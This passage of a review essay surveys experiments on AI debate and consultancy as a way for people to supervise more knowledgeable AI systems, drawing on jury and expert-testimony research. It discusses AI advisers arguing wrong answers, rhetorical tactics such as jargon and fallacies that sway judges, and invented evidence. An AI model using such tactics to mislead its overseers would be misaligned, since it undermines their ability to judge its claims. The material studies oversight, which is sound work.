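of all debates. Suppose *q*₀ is 0.3, so that a judge who goes by the reasons would be right 70 percent of the time without any replies. If *r* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1, she will be right 78 percent of the time. If she can't tell a good objection from a bad one, replies may change her mind equally often in both kinds of debate. With *r* and *f* both at 0.3, she will be right only 58 percent of the time, and would have done better to skip the replies.

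### Two debaters or one adviser

Researchers usually measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with people in every role. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Most of the participants were competitive debaters from New York University. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop.

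The judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04), and the debates took fewer rounds on average (2.7 versus 4.0). The researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates had begun, so the two groups differed in more than the presence of an opponent.

Their analysis of mistaken verdicts suggests why an opponent helps. In 52 percent of those from consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The judge didn't know what to ask for. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has good reason to present whatever the first speaker left out.

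When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent had little to expose. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent). GPT-4 was also a poor opponent, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared.

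A few months later, another experiment with AI debaters did find a benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy, and 60 percent with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

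Khan and colleagues also varied how many candidate arguments the second model could choose from. With an AI judge, more candidates made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. A more persuasive adviser is more dangerous when wrong, but in these debates the extra skill helped the right side more than the wrong one. However, choosing among ready-made arguments pushes debaters toward winning much less strongly than training them to win with reinforcement learning, and the models had already had training that favored honesty.

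An opponent's reply seems to matter. Parrish and colleagues had earlier tested debates of one or two turns on questions from the same collection, and these did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues point out that those debaters never had to defend their arguments against more than one refutation. The judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have paid less attention to the debaters. In Michael and colleagues' own debates, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side had answered the other.

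Neither experiment varied peripheral cues, so the evidence about what moved the judges comes from reading the debates they got wrong. The 2023 experiment had only about 24 of these. The researchers attributed 46 percent of them partly to the honest debater's failure to use important evidence, and 38 percent partly to a judge who missed a clear argument. They blamed rhetoric and style in only 8 percent, and other superficial behavior in 13 percent. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common problem was the correct debater's poor choice of quotations, which occurred in 67 percent of mistaken debate verdicts.

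These figures probably understate the influence of cues. Judges may not know that a confident tone affected them, as Sah and colleagues' participants apparently didn't, so a researcher reading their explanations would miss it. No one checked the correct verdicts for the influence of cues either, and judges may have reached some of them because the correct side sounded better.

### Hidden texts and verified quotations

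Both experiments hid the story from the judge to imitate a person supervising an AI system that knows more than she does. When a debater quoted the story, software marked the quotation as genuine if it matched the text, so the judge could still be sure that those words were in the story, whichever side had quoted them.

Quotations from the story give the judge a way to check claims, which is missing when the judge has only a debater's word that *Consumer Reports* approves of something. They also make refutation easier. If one debater says that the captain never left the ship, the other can quote the sentence in which he does. The human debates revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, so judges did not read enough of it to answer for themselves.

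Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by changing what the debaters could write. An AI judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story, and a judge with no access to the text could not detect it. Their 88 percent result comes from debates in which both sides could prove what the source says.

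Many dishonest advisers succeeded by using a genuine quotation but leaving out the next sentence. An opponent is most useful against this tactic, because they can quote what was left out. But some answers depend on the tone of a whole story, or on something the author never quite states. Khan and colleagues considered the right answer hard to show with quotations in 26 percent of the debates that judges got wrong. Scientific questions may pose the same problem on a larger scale, since a debater might need dozens of papers to show that one striking result is an exception.

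The judge also has to treat checked material differently from unchecked material. AI judges sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people had argued about for years, rather than on an obscure science fiction story that hardly anyone has strong opinions about. They recruited 68 Americans as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and asked them to assess specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The judges said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers that cited sources, and then answered again. The study ran 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with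 two.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among skeptics. Its advantage over consultancy was clear in the mainstream group, but could be due to chance among skeptics (*p* = 0.2).

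Consultancy had little overall effect because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the adviser was right and fell from 61 to 37 percent when the adviser was wrong. Wrong advisers talked judges out of an initially correct answer about half the time. In debates, where judges heard both sides, between 12 and 20 percent of those who started with the correct answer abandoned it, depending on how confident they had been.

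Much of the benefit of having an opponent here was protection against a bad adviser. Someone who already knows her adviser is right would do better without an opponent, but a supervisor of AI systems usually doesn't know that.

Having an opponent may also change what the speakers write. Two AI models classified the persuasive strategies in the transcripts. In both sets of labels, speakers presented conflicting evidence on about 67 percent of claims in debates, compared with 43 to 56 percent in consultancies. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats. This suggests that debate gives the judge more evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence persuaded her.

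Judges remained overconfident after debates, but less so than after consultancies. The average squared error between their stated confidence and the outcome was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50 percent would give an error of 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates and considerably worse after consultancies.

### When one side plays on the judge's biases

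The experiments with a single adviser show that an opponent helps, but they don't show whether an opponent protects the judge from cues. Liu and colleagues' detective debates, in which one side used a rhetorical tactic, test this more directly.

The researchers used four mystery stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had most often thought guilty. Each side first described the case without accusing anyone, then made its accusation, and finally rebutted the other side's. The debaters could interpret the facts freely but were told not to invent any. The judges never saw the story itself.

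Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 debates in all. In the altered debates, one side used one of four tactics:

- **Anchoring.** The debater chose an early fact as the reference point and kept returning to it, even while answering the other side.
- **Fallacies.** The debater reasoned badly in one of seven ways, for example by distorting the opponent's claim or pretending that there were only two possible explanations.
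- **Jargon.** The debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, such as calling a slip in a witness's account "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Length.** The debater gave an extra reason, with facts to support it.

Each of the 369 judges read one debate, with a bonus of $0.50 for naming the culprit. The researchers estimated the effect of the tactics with the equation

log odds of choosing side A = *α* + *βX*,

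where side A is the one that spoke first. *X* is 1 if side A used a tactic, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. The estimates were *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366, so the predicted share choosing side A is 69.3 percent when it used the tactic and 52.0 percent when its opponent did. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points, which is the average shift toward the side with the tactic. The 95 percent interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (*p* = 0.002).

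All four tactics had similar estimates, but none was significant alone, because only 72 to 76 judges saw each one.

| Tactic | Shift toward the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The equation's estimate of 8.6 points averages two quite different results. In the plain debates, 70.8 percent of judges chose the first speaker. When the first speaker used a tactic, 66.9 percent did, so the tactic appears not to have helped. When the second speaker used one, the first speaker's share fell to 49.7 percent. The equation assumes that tactics help both sides equally, and the difference may be chance, since the plain debates had only 72 judges.

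The researchers screened every altered debate on six AI models and rewrote it until at least one model switched to the side with the tactic and none switched away. Because every tactic had already worked on at least one model, the 8.6-point effect is a poor guide to what jargon or a fallacy does in an ordinary debate. It may be a better guide to debates in which an AI system has searched for whatever works.

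The length condition included an extra reason, so it isn't a pure test of a cue. Its estimate was the largest of the four, but the other three were close to the average, so the overall result probably doesn't depend on that condition.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. The opponent kept answering the plain version of the case and never objected to the jargon or pointed out the fallacy, as a real opponent could have. The experiment therefore shows that tactics work when an opponent argues the facts and ignores the tactic. It also had no group of judges who heard only one side, so we can't tell whether the opponent's speeches had already reduced the effect.

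Judges choosing between two suspects named the culprit only about half the time, with or without a tactic, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing. The innocent suspects were hard to rule out, even with a rebuttal from the correct side in each of these debates.

### Speaking order

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75 versus 32 percent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a strong advantage for the first speaker. The second speaker's chance to answer evidently didn't make up for it.

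Their design can't establish that, however, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72 and 66 percent in the first pair and 51 and 29 percent in the second. Speaking first may have helped, or the first pair may have been easier. The six AI models did better on the second pair, naming the culprit in 8 of 12 verdicts in the plain debates, compared with 5 of 12 in the first pair. This is only a hint that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because AI judges have position biases of their own.

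Running each debate in both orders would show whether speaking order affects the verdict. Khan and colleagues did this with their AI judges, and randomized the position of the answers for human judges. They found little position bias among people judging debates. Their debaters wrote each round simultaneously, which may have reduced the advantage of appearing first on the screen. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the first speaker described the case before the other side responded, and the judge may have interpreted everything afterwards in light of that description.

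### What the judges noticed

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the altered debates, 55 percent said yes, but so did 49 percent in the plain debates, which contained no tactic. Only 30 percent correctly named the side that used a tactic, and 11 percent also identified the tactic.

Judges who correctly named the side using the tactic were less likely to have voted for it (48 percent versus 63 percent, *p* = 0.014). They may have spotted the tactic and discounted the argument. But they named the side after giving their verdict, and people tend to think worse of a side they have just rejected, so some may have named it because they had voted against it.

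Even if recognizing the tactic protects judges, it didn't make them more accurate. Judges who correctly named the side using it found the culprit 52 percent of the time, and the others 51 percent. This makes sense, because the tactic was on the correct side in half the debates. A judge who marks down every speaker who uses jargon will sometimes mark down one who is right, so to improve her verdicts she has to set the jargon aside and weigh the rest of the argument.

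Even the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confident judges were also slightly more likely to have sided with the tactic (*p* = 0.048). Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no reliable difference, and judges who knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42 versus 58 percent, *p* = 0.048). With so many comparisons, one or two results just under 0.05 are expected by chance.

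In the 242 explanations that the researchers could classify, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46 percent for the others (86 of 186). This is the most encouraging result, as it suggests that attention to content helps judges reach the right verdict.

Most of the link between citing physical evidence and judging correctly comes from one story, in which a guest stole a diamond necklace and her heels left marks in the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel with large pockets. Judges who cited physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right 29 times out of 34, while the rest were right 4 times out of 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63 versus 76 percent), and in the remaining two stories few judges cited any. Advice to look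 for physical evidence would have helped greatly in the necklace story and very little in the others.

Focusing on physical evidence did not protect judges from the tactics either. Of the 45 who relied on it in altered debates, 31 sided with the debater who used a tactic. A judge can attend to the right kind of evidence and still let a speaker's presentation influence how she interprets it. Chaiken and Maheswaran's careful readers did the same with the ambiguous description of an answering machine.

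### Content and style in public debates

Researchers have also tried to separate content from style in debates between people. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) analyzed 118 debates from Intelligence Squared, an American series in which expert panels argue about public policy in front of an audience. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side whose share of the vote rises more wins (*Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates*, 2016), so a side can win without persuading a majority.

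Wang and colleagues built a statistical model that divides each debate into topics and treats each topic as strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for opponents, however they phrase it. The model also counts features of style, such as questions, pronouns, hedges and emotional words. It predicted the winner in 66 percent of the 118 debates using style alone, and in 74 percent, or nine more debates, using both style and topic strength.

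This suggests that what people argue about matters as well as how they talk. But the model had no labels for which topics were strong. It learned whichever labels best predicted the winners, and in a new debate it has to infer them partly from the speakers' language. For instance, speakers used "we" and negative emotion more on strong topics, and "you" and positive words more on weak ones. Some of the improvement credited to content may therefore come from measuring style in more detail.

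A separate check is more convincing. People who didn't know the outcomes rated 44.4 percent of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30.1 percent of the losers'. But "strong" here means persuasive, as it does in the pretests of persuasion research. There is no established correct answer on whether to abolish the death penalty, so the study can't show that the better-informed side won.

Winners also tended to move the discussion toward topics that were strong for them and weak for their opponents. In a debate with a correct answer, this tactic could help either side. For example, the colonel's accuser would benefit from keeping the discussion on pockets, so the other debater would have to bring the judge's attention back to the carpet.

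### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Courts have relied on opponents to expose bad evidence for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials, and said that if some got through, cross-examination and contrary evidence would help jurors see its faults. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Kovera reviews experiments that tested this assumption.

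Cross-examination helped mock jurors notice some flaws in expert evidence but not others. They recognized that a study lacked a control group when a lawyer with a good grasp of science questioned the expert about it. Similar questioning didn't help them see that a study hadn't measured what it was supposed to, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. A missing control group may be easier to grasp because the lawyer can ask what would have happened without the treatment, and jurors can see that the expert doesn't know.

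The lawyer in those experiments was given good questions. When lawyers planned their own, they rarely included questions about such flaws, and they challenged the validity of a sound study as often as a defective one. An opponent who objects to everything gives the judge no information, because she would hear the same objections whether the evidence was good or bad. AI debaters may well be better at finding flaws than these lawyers were, but a debater assigned to the wrong side still has to object to something, even when the other side's case is sound.

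More worryingly, when a second expert criticized the first, mock jurors came to doubt both and became no better at telling good research from bad. In terms of the formula for replies, the objections hurt sound and unsound cases alike. The exception was an experiment in which the second expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the study's flaws and explain why they undermined its conclusion. Jurors could then follow the criticism themselves, so they no longer had to choose between two people with similar credentials.

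*Individual versus group decision making* reports a more favorable result for cross-examination. Mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one of whom relied on a much better study than the other. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study made jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality, partly by making their deliberations more productive. This may explain why some earlier experiments without deliberation found no benefit. During deliberation, a juror who missed the point of a question can hear another juror explain it more simply.

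Michael and colleagues note another complaint about adversarial trials, that the result depends on which side can afford the better lawyer. Using copies of the same model for both sides avoids this, but it doesn't make their objections equally easy to follow. The watermark argument needs only a date and the name of a mill, while a reply that an earlier owner of the mill used the same mark may require a lot of explanation about the history of papermaking. If that reply is true, the debater making it has to show the judge the earlier mark, just as the second expert used the visual demonstration.

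## Judging conditions that raise or lower the weight of content

An opponent's reply helps only if the judge is motivated and able to follow it. People who set up a debate have some control over both, since they decide how to reward, train and instruct the judge, which questions to debate, and whether other judges also vote. Debate researchers have varied few of these conditions, so much of the evidence comes from juries, which also have to choose between two sides on matters they may know little about.

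### Payment and accountability

Under the heuristic-systematic model (HSM), paying a judge for a correct verdict should make her think longer. Liu and colleagues offered every judge a bonus for naming the culprit, so their experiment can't show whether the bonus made a difference. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and found that payment most often had no effect on average performance. It helped mainly in tasks where extra effort leads to better answers, including some judgment tasks. A debate judge, for example, might find a flaw by rereading the argument.

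A judge is accountable if she expects to have to justify her verdict to an audience. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under particular conditions. People need to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they shouldn't know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy, and it should ask how people reached their judgment rather than whether the outcome was good. People who know the audience's views tend to move toward them, and people who have already made up their minds tend to look for ways to defend their decision.

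In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case, with either the evidence against the defendant or the evidence in his favor first. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave more weight to whatever they read first. The order also affected people who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not those who knew from the start. Telling debate judges in advance that they will have to justify their decisions might likewise reduce any advantage of speaking first.

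Accountability can also backfire. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountable people paid more attention to irrelevant details, which weakened the effect of the useful evidence. A debater could exploit this by burying a good objection under irrelevant facts.

Some motives work against accuracy. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group was more convinced by the study that suited its own view, and reading both moved the groups further apart. Hans also cites research in which people who knew more about science were more biased when evaluating information about climate change. A judge with a political stake in the answer may use extra effort, and even extra knowledge, to defend what she already believes.

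### Time and comprehension

The best evidence that ability matters comes from the distraction experiments, in which a second task made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more so. Having too little time probably affects a judge in a similar way. A written transcript helps only if she uses it to reread what she missed. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after one round, so designers could require judges to wait until each side has answered the other.

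More time does little to help a judge who can't understand the argument. Ratneshwar and Chaiken reported in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion* (1991) that a source's expertise had more influence on people who had trouble understanding a message than on people who understood it. Credentials likewise seemed to matter most to the jurors in Cooper and colleagues' study when the testimony was complex.

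People can know every word of an argument and still misunderstand it, as often happens with statistics. Suppose 1 percent of unrelated people would match the DNA from a crime scene, and the defendant matches. Jurors may conclude that he is 99 percent likely to be guilty, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Or they may make the opposite mistake and ignore the match because many other people would match too.

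The likelihood ratio shows what is wrong with both. If whoever left the DNA committed the crime and is certain to match, the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. If the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 400, the match raises them to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The same match would raise the probability to 99 percent if the other evidence had made the odds even.

The way an expert words a statistic also affects how people judge it. According to Hans, people find a match probability of 0.001 more impressive than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and people who are bad with numbers are less likely to see that 10 percent and 10 out of 100 are the same. She and her coauthors recommend tables and visual displays. Since a debater could pick whichever wording helps its side, a designer might require both sides to give numbers in the same form.

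### Research flaws that jurors notice

Many technical debates will depend on whether a study supports a claim. To test whether jurors can tell, researchers have described sound and flawed versions of the same study to different groups of people. One flawed version has no control group. Another has a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result. In a third, the experimenter's expectations may have influenced how participants behaved.

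In her review for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera describes several experiments in which jurors failed to recognize these flaws, including one she published with McAuliff and Nunez in 2009. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports a slightly better result. 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defense's expert described his own study of witness memory. They rated his evidence lower when the study had no control group than when it was sound, but a confound or a biased experimenter made no detectable difference to their ratings.

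A missing control group may be easier to notice than a confound because many people already know what a control group is for. In a survey that Hans cites, 60 percent of American adults could identify the value of a control group. To notice a confound, a juror has to think of a rival explanation herself, which the students in the Nijmegen experiment almost never did. In a debate, the opponent can supply that explanation.

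Legal experience doesn't seem to help people much in judging the quality of research. When Kovera and McAuliff had trial judges read about an expert's study of workplace sexual harassment, the quality of the study had no effect on whether the judges would admit it as evidence. Training in research methods looks more promising. Kovera mentions that advanced graduate students in psychology were much better at evaluating statistics and research methods than advanced law students, though people who choose to study psychology may differ in other ways.

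Hans cites a few studies in which tutorials or short training helped people understand statistics and causation. She also describes a video about the patent system that greatly increased viewers' knowledge, though some patent lawyers objected that it favored the patent office's view and might bias jurors. Training for debate judges carries a similar risk. If the error in every practice debate is in the longer or more technical case, for example, judges may learn to vote against such cases instead of looking for the error.

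Better information about a study may not change the verdict either. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, cues to a study's quality had no detectable effect on whether people thought a defendant was guilty. The researchers warn against making too much of this result because their case summaries were short, the research always favored innocence, and participants had no competing evidence to weigh it against.

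### Checklists, verdict forms and warnings

A checklist can prompt a judge to ask questions she wouldn't have thought of. Hans and her colleagues tested one in a mock trial about DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. Jurors watched a one-hour video in which two experts disagreed about the evidence. The researchers varied whether jurors could take notes, ask the experts questions, consult a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or use a checklist that guided them through the decision.

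Jurors with notebooks or checklists did better, while taking notes and asking questions made no difference. Hans adds that notes and questions have often helped in other studies, so jurors may have needed them less in such a short trial. A debate transcript already gives judges much of what the notebook provided, but a glossary would be easy to add. A checklist has to suit the question, since a prompt to look for physical evidence would have suited only one of Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

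Courts sometimes use a verdict form that makes jurors answer specific questions, much like a checklist. Researchers have done little to test such forms, although most respondents in one survey of people involved in criminal trials expected them to help. Hans also describes a groundwater pollution case in which the jury asked the judge what one question on the form meant, received a confusing answer and guessed wrong. The jury's answers then contradicted one another, which led to the reversal of its decision. A form for debate judges might ask which objection each side failed to answer, but designers would need to test the wording first.

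Following a warning means ignoring something, which seems to be harder. Courts rely on warnings when jurors hear inadmissible evidence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes earlier research in which such evidence made jurors more likely to convict and instructions to disregard it did not work.

However, inadmissible evidence is often informative. A juror who wants the right verdict has a reason to consider an illegally obtained confession, while a debate judge has no such reason to be impressed by jargon. But trying not to think about something can keep it in mind, and people may resent being told what to ignore. Sandberg and colleagues used theories about both problems to design strategies for jurors, such as giving them a substantive reason to disregard the evidence or having them commit to disregarding it.

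A warning to a debate judge could also include a reason, such as "both debaters can write like experts whether or not they are right", instead of only the instruction "ignore technical language". Even a warning that helps judges recognize a tactic may not improve their verdicts, since the judges who recognized one in Liu and colleagues' debates were no more accurate than the rest.

Real jurors often attend to content without prompting. In Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses, Diamond and colleagues counted 257 questions to experts in fifty civil trials. Hans reports that only 5.8 percent were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. However, the questions can't show whether an expert's credentials affected how much jurors believed the answers.

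### Close cases

In 1966, Kalven and Zeisel proposed that jurors' sympathies affect how they resolve doubts about the evidence but seldom lead them to knowingly defy it. If so, irrelevant factors should matter most when the evidence is weak or ambiguous. Researchers call this the *liberation hypothesis* because such evidence frees jurors to follow their feelings.

Reskin and Visher (1986), in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, studied jurors' decisions in 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. Observers recorded the evidence in court, and the researchers interviewed 331 jurors afterwards. They looked for four kinds of evidence that are hard to dispute: a recovered weapon, an injury to the victim, an eyewitness, and other physical evidence. They called a case strong if the prosecution presented at least two of these, and weak otherwise. They also recorded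 the jurors' attitudes toward crime and their impressions of the defendant and the woman who had accused him.

| | Strong cases | Weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 23 | 15 |
| Trials that ended in conviction | 91% | 53% |
| Jurors' average belief in guilt before deliberating (1 to 4) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Variation in that belief explained by attitudes and personal impressions | 6% | About 40% |

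When the defendant had a job, jurors' belief in his guilt was almost a full point lower on the four-point scale in weak cases, but no different in strong ones. When jurors thought the woman had poor moral character, their belief in his guilt was about 0.7 points lower in weak cases, but only 0.1 points lower in strong ones. Whether she had been careless was also irrelevant, but jurors who thought she had been leaned toward innocence in both weak and strong cases.

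The study probably overstates this contrast. Jurors in strong cases averaged 3.5 on a scale that ends at 4, which left little variation to explain. The 128 jurors in the weak cases came from only 15 trials, so the effect of employment depends on a few defendants. The interviews also took place after the verdict, so some jurors may have judged the woman harshly because they had already decided to acquit.

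Other studies of real trials also find that the evidence matters a great deal. *Evidentiary, extraevidentiary, and deliberation process predictors of real jury verdicts* (2016) covers 114 criminal trials and finds that convictions were strongly related to the strength of the prosecution's evidence. Myers, in *Rule Departures and Making Law*, found that felony juries largely followed the evidence, although the choice of victim and the seriousness of the charge had some influence. When researchers ask trial judges how they would have decided, most agree with the jury. According to Hans, judges and juries disagree mainly when the evidence is ambiguous enough to justify either verdict.

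A cue can decide more verdicts in close cases even if people always give it the same weight. Suppose a speaker's manner adds 0.5 to the log odds that the judge will side with him. If the arguments are evenly balanced, his chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent. If the arguments alone give him log odds of 3, it rises only from 95 to 97 percent. Jurors may therefore be just as susceptible to irrelevant factors in strong cases as in close ones, even though the evidence in strong cases outweighs those factors.

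A debater with the wrong answer has an incentive to make the case look close. The verdict depends on how the arguments look to the judge, even if an expert would find the question easy. Debate designers can't strengthen the evidence for the correct answer, but they can choose narrower questions on which the judge can see that one side is clearly right.

### Juries choosing between two experts

In the cross-examination experiment from *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene also measured what jurors gained from deliberating. They assigned 192 students to 32 six-person juries, each with three members who scored high on need for cognition and three who scored low. The juries heard a recorded trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on PCBs.

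One expert relied on a published rat study with a control group and a realistic method of exposure, while the other relied on an unpublished study with neither. The experts had similar credentials, and the researchers varied which side had the better study. They counted a verdict as correct if it agreed with the better study.

All the jurors heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of them also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. The table shows, on a six-point scale, how much more credible jurors found the expert with the better study.

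| Cross-examination | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions only | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Personal questions and flaws in the study | 0.07 | 1.55 |

Even jurors who had heard about the flaws hardly distinguished between the experts until they had deliberated.

The effect on verdicts is less clear. A score from 1 to 22 combined each juror's verdict and confidence, with 22 meaning complete confidence in the correct verdict. Jurors who heard about the flaws scored about one point higher than the others both before deliberation (16.3 versus 15.3) and after it (17.5 versus 16.5). By these averages, deliberation helped both groups equally. But Salerno and colleagues report that it helped consistently only when jurors had heard about the flaws, and that among jurors who had not, those low in need for cognition became slightly less accurate. Their statistical model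 supports this finding, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the averages.

In the transcripts, about 80 percent of the comments on the experts concerned the content of their testimony, and 14 percent concerned cues such as credentials and fees. Surprisingly, juries that devoted a larger share of these comments to cues were more likely to reach the correct verdict (*p* = 0.048). Among juries that had heard about the flaws, this held for comments from jurors who already favored the correct side, but not for comments from the others. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who understood the research won over the rest by adding simple points about the experts themselves.

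This finding is a correlation among 32 juries, only 13 of which agreed on the correct verdict, so it needs replication. It also gives little reassurance about cues in debate. The cues were unrelated to which study was better, so they could help only if the jurors who were right used them more effectively. In a debate, both sides can use cues, and the debater with the wrong answer may need them more.

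### Debate judges, alone and in groups

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, as individual judges and in groups, on debates about ten scientific and technical topics. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research on them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges chose an answer before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser, and some then discussed the debate with others.

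| What judges did | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then joined a discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, then joined a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The "after" figures in the last two rows were measured before the discussion. Only the gain in the second row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Of the 92 judges in that row, 19 switched to the correct answer and 4 switched away from it. Because most had started with a wrong answer, random switching would also have raised accuracy, but only 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would have been to the correct answer.

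A final accuracy of 57.6 percent among 92 people could be luck. Combining the three groups that read debates gives a firmer estimate. Of those 324 people, 48.5 percent were right before reading the debate and 58.6 percent after it. That gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline result, but the final accuracy is reliably better than guessing.

The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the 92 people who only read a debate.

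To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined the answers they had already given. A simple majority was right in 45 groups (62.5 percent). Giving more weight to confident judges raised this only slightly, to 47 groups (65.3 percent). The same weighted method was right in 45.8 percent of groups when applied to the judges' answers from before the debate.

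Voting helps because judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

When *p* is 0.59, a majority vote is correct about 63 percent of the time, close to the reported result. When *p* is 0.45, that falls to 43 percent. If a debater's tactic fools most judges, a vote will therefore make the verdict less accurate. Judges who share a weakness also don't make independent mistakes.

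Judges' confidence could also help designers decide which verdicts to use. Among Carro and colleagues' judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all the judges in that analysis. But Liu and colleagues' most confident judges were right less than half the time, so designers would be wise to first test whether confidence predicts accuracy on questions with known answers.

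Discussions of 3 to 10 minutes did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. The mock juries had up to half an hour and had to try to agree, which may have given them more reason to explain the evidence to one another.

Discussion had larger effects on AI judges. Carro and colleagues prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, then had them discuss the debates in panels. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer.

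| Panel | Minority judge had the correct answer | Minority judge had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong. Wrong judges gave way more often when the panel mixed different models, although the difference between identical and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 percent, while requiring three identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. The judges in mixed panels were also prompted with different personas, which may explain part of the benefit.

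Diversity seems to help people as well. Hans describes two mock-jury studies in which members of diverse juries made more high-quality contributions to the discussion.

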